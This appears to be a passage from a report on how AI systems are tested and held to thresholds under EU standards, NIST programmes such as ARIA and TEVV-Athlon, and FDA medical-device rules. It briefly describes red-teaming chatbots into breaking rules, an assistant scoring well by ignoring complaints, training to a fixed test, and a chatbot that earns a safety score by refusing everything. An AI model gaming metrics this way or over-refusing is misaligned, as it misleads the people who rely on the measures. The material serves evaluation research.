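With 200 applicants in each group, the margin of error is almost ten percentage points, so the test can't show whether the software stays within the company's three-point limit. Even with 2,000 in each group, the margin is about three points. A company could therefore carry out its test plan faithfully and learn almost nothing about whether the software meets its criterion.

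Clause 9 sets out a hierarchy of risk controls. Article 9 of the Act already gives the basic order. Providers should first design a risk out as far as technically feasible, then add protective measures for what they cannot eliminate, and also give users information and training. The hiring company would therefore have to try to fix a bias before resorting to a warning in the manual. It also verifies that its measures work and evaluates the residual risk. Clause 10 covers the overall residual risk, since small risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. For example, women, older applicants and people with foreign degrees might each face a small disadvantage, and an older woman with a foreign degree might face all three.

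Under clauses 11 and 12, the company reviews its risk management and keeps collecting information after the product is on sale. If complaints show that the software performs worse than it did in tests, the company has to consider what action to take.

This procedure is thorough and focuses much more on the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does. But the scope states that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the company again chooses its own limit.

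The draft places some constraints on that choice. The criteria must be objective, and an annex discusses the evidence for them. The provider must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft defines as what people currently accept as good practice. An authority could use this requirement against a company whose limit was far looser than everyone else's. But a state of the art is hard to establish when providers choose their own measures and need not publish comparable results. Nobody can tell whether three points is good practice if one company reports differences in rejection rates and another reports how often recruiters agree with its ranking.

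The draft takes its sentence about acceptable risk levels almost word for word from ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and borrows from that standard elsewhere too. This approach works tolerably well in medicine because other standards set many of the limits. IEC 60601-1, for example, limits how much electric current may leak from medical equipment into a patient. The AI draft likewise notes that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for a particular system, but no harmonised standard of that kind exists yet for hiring software.

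### Can a standard fix the thresholds?

In 2024 the Joint Research Centre told the standards bodies that the Commission needed European AI standards to add a "system and product-centric view", because international ones mostly dealt with organisations and their objectives. It said the standards should also be sufficiently prescriptive, since a document containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity and overly abstract requirements would be counterproductive. Providers should have to show through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their safety measures work.

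The European Commission's checklist for reviewing finished standards is similarly demanding. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. A quality-management standard fits the last criterion poorly, though the Act requires one. A strict reader could also object to prEN 18228 because it lets the provider choose the acceptable level of risk, which is the most consequential choice in the procedure.

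However, the JRC concedes that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds "for every high-risk AI system", or describe in full how to measure them. It says the same about robustness. This is surely right for standards that apply to all sectors because, as with ISO/IEC 5338, no single error rate would suit every product.

Its solution is a layer of general requirements under which providers must show that the thresholds they chose are "demonstrably appropriate". This would be better than an unexplained number, because the hiring company would have to justify its three points, perhaps by comparing the software with human recruiters, and a critic could examine the reasoning. But most Annex III providers assess themselves, so the same company would choose the threshold, write the justification and accept it. There may be no outside critic, and an authority might look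 at the file only after something had gone wrong.

The concession also doesn't rule out fixed thresholds for narrower groups of products. The JRC mentions more specific accuracy standards already in progress for computer vision and language processing. These will probably help with measurement, but they group products by technique, and acceptable error depends on use. A camera system that checks welds and one that checks passports may calculate accuracy the same way but need different pass marks. Setting pass marks would require standards for particular uses, such as ranking job applicants, and none of the Commission's ten subjects was specific to a use.

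The 2026 amendment takes a step in that direction for AI in regulated products. It calls on the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law. The new standards are supposed to build on the harmonised standards cited under both laws, but those for the AI Act largely don't exist yet.

### Who gets to decide

Setting a threshold for hiring software means deciding how much unequal treatment society will accept, which is as much a political question as a technical one. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that EU laws should not rely on standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. The draft risk-management standard comes close to doing this in an annex that discusses how to set criteria for acceptable interference with fundamental rights.

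In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the AI standards. It also cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, release minutes and working documents, and make consultants name their clients.

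The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the court's reasoning does not extend to drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The Commission's position is legally coherent, but it gives the public a right to read the rules only after the committee has made the important decisions.

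There is little evidence on who dominates the committee. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. A questionnaire the committee launched in March 2025 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of its experts. This is evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but a head count doesn't measure influence, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, which the complainant wanted them to disclose. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Trade unions and consumer groups also take part, with EU funding. The consumer body ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, including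 those for AI.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. Anjinho also stressed that measures with such a large role in carrying out EU law call for transparency, and she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage it (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's powers here are limited because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own confidentiality rules.

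Those rules might change. The Commission presented a plan to speed up standard-setting in October 2026, and it had already been considering changes to the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation. KAN (2025), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, welcomed several of the earlier ideas, including more transparency about who takes part, a guaranteed minimum of civil-society participation in committees that the EU helps to fund, and stronger voting rights for civil-society groups. But it is hard to speed up standard-setting while widening participation. JTC 21 fell behind largely because its members could not agree, and giving more people a real vote will not make agreement easier.

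Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver or if their standards fall short. These give the same presumption of conformity as the bodies' standards, and member states vote on them, so elected governments would share responsibility for any thresholds. The Commission said in its February reply that it had no plans to use this power and was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

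## The United States' attempts to standardise AI testing and benchmarks

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, like the EU's AI Act, for work on AI testing to support. Most American work on AI testing comes from NIST, the federal measurement agency, which publishes voluntary guidance. Its recent work includes an outline for an international testing standard, a framework for designing assessments, two documents on benchmarks and two testing programmes. These deal with how AI systems perform, which ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 barely touch, but they leave the choice of tests and pass marks mostly to whoever does the testing.

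### A testing standard without test methods

NIST's 2025 outline describes a future "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST writes a zero draft with public input, then gives it to a standards committee as a starting point. This one will go to the American committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's SC 42. If SC 42 takes it up, NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than any other contributor. At the end of July 2026 the testing standard was still only an outline, according to NIST, while a companion zero draft on documenting models and datasets had just reached its first full public version.

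The planned standard would help an organisation define its objectives, turn them into requirements and choose suitable test methods. An appendix would list common methods with their strengths and weaknesses. The standard will not prescribe test methods, because NIST considers the field to be "developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point".

Suppose an online shop wants to use an AI assistant, built on another company's language model, to answer customers' questions and issue refunds. Like other buyers, the shop knows how it will use the product but not how the model works, and its tests will often give only probabilistic results. AI systems are also difficult to take apart, and their behaviour is difficult to prove mathematically. NIST names several other obstacles the shop would face.

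| Obstacle | What it means for the shop |
|---|---|
| Goals are hard to turn into measurements | "Good service" could mean a quick answer, a correct refund or a happy customer |
| Training data may be unavailable or too large to review | The shop can't check what the model learned about refunds |
| Components affect each other unpredictably | A model that does well alone may fail once it has access to the order database |
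| Relevant conditions are hard to specify or hold constant | Customers describe the same problem in countless ways |
| People behave differently in real use | Customers may argue, lie or change their minds halfway through |

Reliability, meaning that repeated measurements agree, also trades off against validity. The shop could measure how long the assistant takes to close a complaint. Two testers would get similar results, but an assistant that closed complaints by ignoring them would score well. Customer interviews would reveal more about the service, but the results would depend partly on the interviewer. NIST warns that simplifying a concept can make its measurement more reliable but less valid. It also expects that some contested objectives, such as certain kinds of ethical behaviour, may never be fully testable.

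The outline is more demanding about reporting. Evaluators should explain what they could and could not measure, how accurate and general their results are, which conditions affected them, and how the results are likely to change over time. They should also give reasons for their choices. A laboratory that crash-tests a car seat can keep this part short because the federal procedure already specifies most of the method. Without a common procedure, evaluators have to justify their method in every report, and readers have to judge whether the justification is sound.

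The speed of change is a good reason not to fix a particular set of chatbot prompts in an international standard, which could be out of date before it was published, but it's a weaker reason to leave out all methods. NIST itself describes supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as relatively mature and having "well-established TEVV methods". The scaffolding tool probably belongs to this category. For such products, the main obstacle is probably agreeing on what to require, which won't become much easier as the technology settles.

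### The TEVV-Athlon framework

In August 2026, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), which was open for public comment until 6 October. The draft presents a method for building a customised assessment of any kind of AI system, from simple statistical models to agents, which take actions themselves to carry out tasks.

The method has four stages: "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate" (Marks, 2026, *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*). The shop would first state what it needs to know, for example whether the assistant can issue refunds without a human approving each one. It would then decide what to measure and build the tests, run them, and work out what the results mean for its decision.

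The finished assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, consists of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. In the shop's case, one Event could be a session in which employees try to talk the assistant into refunds they aren't owed, and another could be a week's trial with real customers. A questionnaire for those customers could be a Tool. The data might inform Blocks such as refund accuracy and customer trust, which both bear on whether the assistant handles refunds well. NIST constructs an example TEVV-Athlon in the draft to illustrate the approach, but other products don't have to pass it.

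Marks, a technology risk consultant, thinks this flexibility is a strength because a standard list of tests would encourage companies to get good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. NIST's draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. If every AI shop assistant had to pass the same refund test, developers would train their assistants for that test, and buyers would learn less and less from a pass about how an assistant treats customers. NIST therefore recommends combining several methods and testing in real conditions.

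This is a real problem with fixed tests, but letting companies design their own doesn't solve it. Car-seat makers can also tune their products to the sled test, but every seat still goes through the same simulated crash. A company that writes its own test can more easily favour its product, and may do so unintentionally, since it will tend to test the situations it designed the product for. Results from different companies' tests would also be as hard to compare as those from ISO/IEC 42119.

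### The ARIA pilot

NIST has also run a broad assessment itself, in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications, all based on generative AI. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reported the results.

The applications attempted one or more of three harmless tasks, each representing a more serious risk. In "TV Spoilers", the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. In "Meal Planner", it had to respect users' diets and preferences, a task that represented risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias. In "Pathfinder", it gave travel advice, where the risk was confidently stating falsehoods, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

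NIST (2025) used three types of test for each task:

- **Model testing** used a fixed list of prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for a person with coeliac disease.
- **Red teaming** had people try to make the application break its rules.
- **Field testing** had people use the application for a purpose of their own, such as planning a trip, and then fill in a questionnaire.

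An application broke the rules if it released prohibited content or withheld content it was allowed to give. This is sensible, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect safety score.

Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues. Their raw data include 741 judgements on whether an application had broken a rule. They answered yes in 185 cases and no in 445, and couldn't tell in the other 111 (15%). A smaller, calibrated set of 267 judgements contains 49 violations (18%). Neither set measures how often applications fail in ordinary use, since some of the dialogues came from people who were trying to cause failures. But if trained people often can't tell whether a chatbot broke a written rule, a pass mark based on that rule would be hard to enforce.

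NIST combined the annotators' labels and the testers' answers into the Contextual Robustness Index, a score from 0 to 10 on which higher means riskier. It published three examples:

| Test | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
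| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In each example the overall score equals the worst of the three test scores. People who used the meal planner in the field test ran into few problems, but it did badly on the fixed prompts, which included nut allergies and coeliac disease. Averaging its three scores would have given 4.16 and hidden much of the problem. However, this task had only eight fixed prompts, so the high score is based on very little material.

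Users and annotators also disagreed. In the field tests of the travel and meal applications, users' answers gave lower risk scores (1.67 and 2.03) than the annotators' labels (3.06 and 3.56). Customers can be satisfied with a wrong answer, so a business shouldn't rely on satisfaction surveys alone. For the television application, users' answers gave a higher risk score (5.00) than the annotators' labels (3.58).

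The pilot showed that one assessment can combine these kinds of evidence, but it didn't establish how to act on the resulting score. NIST cautions against comparing the three applications, since each had a different task, and it is still working on how to include measurement uncertainty. The meal planner's score of 6.30 doesn't mean that it failed, because ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The article also reports that future versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own tolerance for risk.

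Substitute tasks also raise a question of construct validity. An application might keep the ending of a series secret and still reveal a customer's home address, because hiding plot twists and protecting personal data may depend on different abilities. The pilot's results can't show whether success at one predicts success at the other.

### What benchmarks measure

Most published figures about AI models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They are cheap to run and easy to repeat. The shop would probably see a table of benchmark scores before any other evidence about the model behind its assistant.

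Many of these benchmarks are methodologically weak. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its creators chose the tasks and scored the answers, and what they concluded. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, choosing tasks because they were easy to get. Around half tried to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition.

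The review gives the example of mathematics exams that students take without a calculator. The questions use easy numbers, so a model's score may not predict how it does with awkward ones. The review shows that a buyer can't assume that a test labelled "reasoning" measures reasoning, or that a two-point lead reflects a real difference. However, it covers academic papers, and a benchmark without error bars can still contain good questions.

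In January 2026, NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It describes three groups of practices, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST had apparently not finalised the document by July 2026, when new international guidance still cited the public draft.

To apply the draft, the shop could first define its objective and look for a benchmark that fits, perhaps one that simulates customer-service conversations. Next it would design a protocol that sets details such as the wording of the prompts and the number of attempts at each task. The shop should document these settings because small changes in wording can alter the score. It would then run the test, track the results and look for bugs. Finally, it would calculate the uncertainty, share details of the test, and limit its claims to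 what the evidence supports. NIST also suggests that evaluators consider releasing results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, full transcripts.

All this would make a benchmark score much easier to interpret, but the shop would still have to decide what score to require. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other American civil-society groups, asked NIST to recommend what organisations should do when a test shows that a system is harmful or "unfit for its purpose". It also asked that evaluators test explicitly for discrimination when a system is used in areas such as housing, lending and employment.

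The alliance had tried the draft on language models that recommend homes to buyers, checking for racial steering, which means directing people to different neighbourhoods according to race. It concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when defining what to measure. An evaluator could follow all the later practices and still never check for steering. Automated scoring also missed some invented information and faulty prompts, which people found only by reading the raw data.

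### The international network's guidance

*Best Practice*, new guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The network, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a group of government evaluators from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom.

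It asks evaluators to write down precisely what they want to measure, known as the construct, before choosing a test. If the construct has several parts, they should measure each one separately. For the shop, "handles refunds" includes understanding the complaint, applying the policy and entering the right amount. Evaluators could not tell from a single score which of these went wrong.

Evaluators should then justify why the benchmark is a measure of the construct, and read some of its questions themselves where possible. To improve external validity, the test should resemble real use. A test in which customers state their order number and problem in one neat sentence would poorly predict how the assistant handles a long, angry message about two different orders.

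The network also gives advice on two common sources of misleading scores. One is contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions or very similar ones during training, so its score may reflect memory. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk. The other is automatic grading, often by a second language model. Automatic graders can be biased, and evaluators who want to automate may favour qualities that are easy for a machine to score. The network recommends checking a representative sample of these grades against human judgements.

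Another difficulty is deciding how hard to try to get good results from a model. If evaluators give every model the same prompt, the conditions are equal, but the prompt may suit one model badly. If they adapt the prompt to each model, they learn more about what each can do, but perhaps less about what an ordinary customer will experience. The network says the choice depends on the purpose of the test. A shop comparing suppliers, for example, would want to test models with the settings it will use in practice.

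The scope of the guidance is narrow. It mainly covers tests of capability and leaves out:

- designing new evaluations
- interpreting the results
- red teaming
- tests of agents that use tools or carry out long tasks
- expert assessment of specialised work
- a model's propensity, meaning how likely it is to behave in a certain way
- studies of how much a model improves what people can do

It refers readers to other publications for some of the topics it excludes, and says that many of its practices also apply to agents. The shop's assistant is an agent, but the shop mainly wants to know how often the assistant will do something harmful and whether that is acceptable, and the excluded topics cover most of that question. The publication leaves them out partly because automated benchmarks are likely to be among the first tests a new evaluator runs, and the network may cover other methods later.

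### How much a score can tell

Even a well-chosen benchmark gives only an estimate, and evaluators often don't say what they are estimating. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a 2026 report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included.

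Suppose the shop's assistant gets 80% of 500 test cases right, and that the cases are independent of one another. If they are a random sample of ordinary refund requests, the 95% margin of error for its generalized accuracy is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. The true figure for such requests is therefore likely to be between 76.5% and 83.5%. A rival assistant that scored 82% would not clearly be better.

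The margin depends on the cases being independent. If the 500 cases were 50 situations, each reworded ten times, and the assistant always got either all ten versions right or all ten wrong, there would be only 50 independent results, and the margin would rise to about 11 points. No version of the formula covers kinds of request that weren't tested. An assistant that is 80% accurate on refunds for damaged goods could be right 95% of the time on delivery questions, or 30% of the time on suspected fraud. Adding 10,000 cases about damaged goods would shrink the margin, but the shop would learn nothing more about the assistant's accuracy on fraud.

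Repeating the same questions may or may not help. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the assistant gets case $i$ right. If testers run each of $n$ cases $K$ times, the variance of the average score, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nK}$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ between cases, which reflects that some cases are harder than others, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which reflects inconsistency on the same case. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so only the second part of the formula counts.

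Imagine two assistants that both average 80%. One always fails on the same 100 cases and always succeeds on the other 400. The other has an 80% chance of success on every case. Their margins of error, in percentage points, would be as follows:

| Quantity and number of runs | Always fails on the same cases | 80% chance on every case |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one run | 0 | 3.5 |
| Benchmark accuracy, five runs | 0 | 1.6 |
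| Generalized accuracy, one run | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Generalized accuracy, five runs | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Repeating the test on the assistant with fixed failures adds no information about new cases, so the shop would have to write more of them. Real systems fall between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully report that its model beat a rival on a benchmark without evidence that it would win on a new set of similar questions.

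Keller and colleagues recommend a technique called a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the chance $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the question's difficulty $b_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i$$

The analysis treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. This can give narrower margins of error for the same data, but it requires extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

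They tried the technique on 22 language models and three well-known benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On each of two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each individual question in the first task, about small tables of data, than in the second, about whether logical arguments were valid, but the averages did not show this difference.

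### Reliability and the cost of failures

For the shop, that difference could matter more than the average. If the assistant always fails on gift card refunds, the shop can send those to a person, but no simple rule will catch errors that occur at random on one request in five. An assistant with an 80% chance of handling any request correctly has only a 33% chance of handling the same request correctly five times in a row ($0.8^5$).

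Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST should treat reliability as a separate goal of evaluation. Its researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and simulated technical faults. They divide reliability into four parts, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with a long history of safety engineering:

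| Part of reliability | Question for the shop |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same request get the same result each time? |
| Robustness | Does the assistant still work if a customer words the request differently or the database is slow? |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it is likely to be wrong? |
| Safety | When it fails, how much damage does it do? |

The models became much more accurate between early 2024 and late 2025, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong, so the shop couldn't rely on such an assistant to pass difficult cases to a human.

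The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. Newer models may well be more reliable. But reliability would still be worth measuring, because an average counts a badly formatted message and a deleted database as one failure each, however good the model is.

Transcripts, the full records of agents' actions, were especially useful for finding out what had gone wrong. On τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, the researchers used a language model to check transcripts against a set of rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which did not show up in the final accuracy scores. The benchmark also contained errors. When an answer key was wrong, an agent that confidently gave the right answer looked overconfident. After the researchers limited the analysis to verified tasks, predictability scores improved for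 almost all agents.

Princeton also wants evaluators to say whether a product will assist a person or act alone. An assistant that is right 90% of the time may be useful if an employee approves each refund, but not if it issues refunds itself. This comes close to asking for acceptance criteria. The comment notes that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of failure, and suggests that thresholds could guide decisions on deploying AI in a similar way, but it doesn't propose any figures. Thresholds for rare, severe failures would also require far more testing than five runs per task.

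### Testing on hidden data

NIST's other testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), addresses contamination by testing models on sequestered data, which the developers never see. NIST launched it in July 2026 with results from a single model and three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos (NIST, 2026).

Participants provide either data or a model. A data provider submits a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and learns how leading models perform on the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Buyers get a neutral tester and questions that the model can't have memorised, both of which are rare in a developer's own benchmark table.

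The shop could in principle offer a set of its old refund cases, with the correct decisions, and see which model handled them best. That would be better evidence than a general test of reasoning. But NIST will accept very few additional tests and models in the current phase, and will choose early data providers partly by how easily their tests fit into the system and how much impact they would have. The long-term aim is hundreds of tests.

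Keeping the test data secret doesn't guarantee that the test is relevant. NIST's *FAQs* on the programme advise against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and say that wider conclusions might become possible in some circumstances after many more tests. They also state that NIST's reports do not endorse any product. The shop could learn from AITE that one model made the right refund decision in 92% of its old cases and another in 88%. It would still have to test the finished assistant with its own database, rules and customers, and decide whether 92% was good enough to let the assistant pay out money.

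## Medical AI, from cleared devices to health chatbots

Makers of all but the simplest medical devices must give a regulator evidence about the product itself before they can sell it. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 AI products on the FDA's list in September 2026, most of them for reading scans. Medicine has in some ways worked out how to assess AI, but the evidence behind a cleared device is often thinner than a patient might assume, and the makers of most health chatbots never submit them to the regulator.

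### Clearance by comparison

In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for flagging possible strokes on brain scans will probably use the FDA's 510(k) pathway. The company picks a similar device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and shows that its own product is "substantially equivalent". This means that the two have the same intended use, and that any technical differences raise no new kinds of safety question and leave the new product at least as safe and effective. By the end of 2025, 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices had taken this route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The rest used more demanding pathways, such as De Novo, which is for new kinds of device that have no predicate and requires the maker to show safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison to one.

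The FDA authorised the first stroke-flagging software, Viz.ai's ContaCT, through De Novo in 2018 and wrote a regulation for the whole category. Later products can enter it by comparison with earlier ones. The regulation requires performance testing and suggests measures such as sensitivity (the share of strokes the software flags) and specificity (the share of patients without a stroke that it doesn't flag), but it sets no pass mark. An applicant typically runs its software on a few hundred stored scans that specialists have labelled, and compares the results with those of an earlier product, the predicate. These results give a hospital far more information about the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would, but they don't show that stroke patients get treated sooner or recover better.

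Comparison can also let gaps in the evidence pass down a chain of predicates, each cleared by reference to the one before, as Lunde (2026) argues in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. If every new product could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent, the fifth successor could be ten points less sensitive than the original. FDA reviewers would probably notice a decline that large, but the comparison itself does not prevent it.

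Lunde linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The count depends on matching product names across databases, so it may miss some trials. Some devices, such as software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, arguably don't need a mortality study. Even so, three is a very small number for a list that grew by a record 331 devices in 2025, according to MedTech Dive.

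### Updates agreed in advance

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application. This rule works better for a hip implant than for software that its developer retrains every few months. A predetermined change-control plan lets the FDA authorise certain future changes together with the original product. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), years before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them. The FDA finalised its guidance on change-control plans for AI in December 2024.

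In a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker of the stroke software, for example, might plan to support a new brand of scanner. Its protocol could require tests on 300 scans from that brand and a sensitivity of at least 90%. If the new version reaches 90%, the company can release it without another application. Otherwise, it has to keep selling the old version or apply to the FDA again.

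This is one of the few arrangements in which an AI developer commits to acceptance criteria before testing and a regulator reads them first. The developer still proposes the thresholds, and a plan can cover only changes the developer foresees. Writing a plan would be hard for a product built on another company's language model, because that company may change the model whenever it chooses.

### What recalls reveal

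The best-known study of what happens to AI devices after clearance is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025). In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database. They also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported clinical validation, either on past patients' data or in a prospective trial.

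Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. Each pairing of a recall number with a device counted as one event, so a single fault could produce several. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 events, and delays or loss of function caused another 44. Seventy-nine events (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. A recall in this sense can be a software fix or a warning to users, and the product often stays in use, but 108 of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended.

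Recalled devices without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on past data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Recalls were more strongly associated with the manufacturer being listed on a stock exchange (odds ratio 5.9). The researchers suggest that investors push companies to launch early, though listed companies may also sell more units, which gives faults more chances to show up. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

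Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, presumably many of the same ones, and at first sight found much the same thing:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference shrank once they adjusted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped (1.6% to 16.8%, and 1.2% to 12.7%). Whether the product included hardware was a better predictor. Recalls affected 12% of products that combined software with a device, against 2% of standalone software, and Lee and colleagues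 had not adjusted for this. Missing validation probably raises the risk of recall, but the size of the effect is unknown.

The "reported" category also includes some thin evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier analysis of 903 devices, found that only four of the 13 recalled devices with clinical studies came with details of the study's design.

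More than 90% of the devices in both recall studies had no recall, but this is limited evidence that they are safe, because a recall requires somebody to notice a fault. If software misses a third of its cases, each hospital sees a few missed patients, as it did before it bought the software, and has no particular reason to blame the product.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals used a tool from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. The Epic Sepsis Model scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerted staff when the score was high. Epic had not taken it through FDA clearance. In its documentation, Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

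In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, meaning a test by outsiders on patients the developer had not used. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the results were as follows:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
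| Sepsis (2,552 stays) | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis (35,903 stays) | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors and nurses had already caught most of the cases it found. It flagged 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, who had not received antibiotics promptly.

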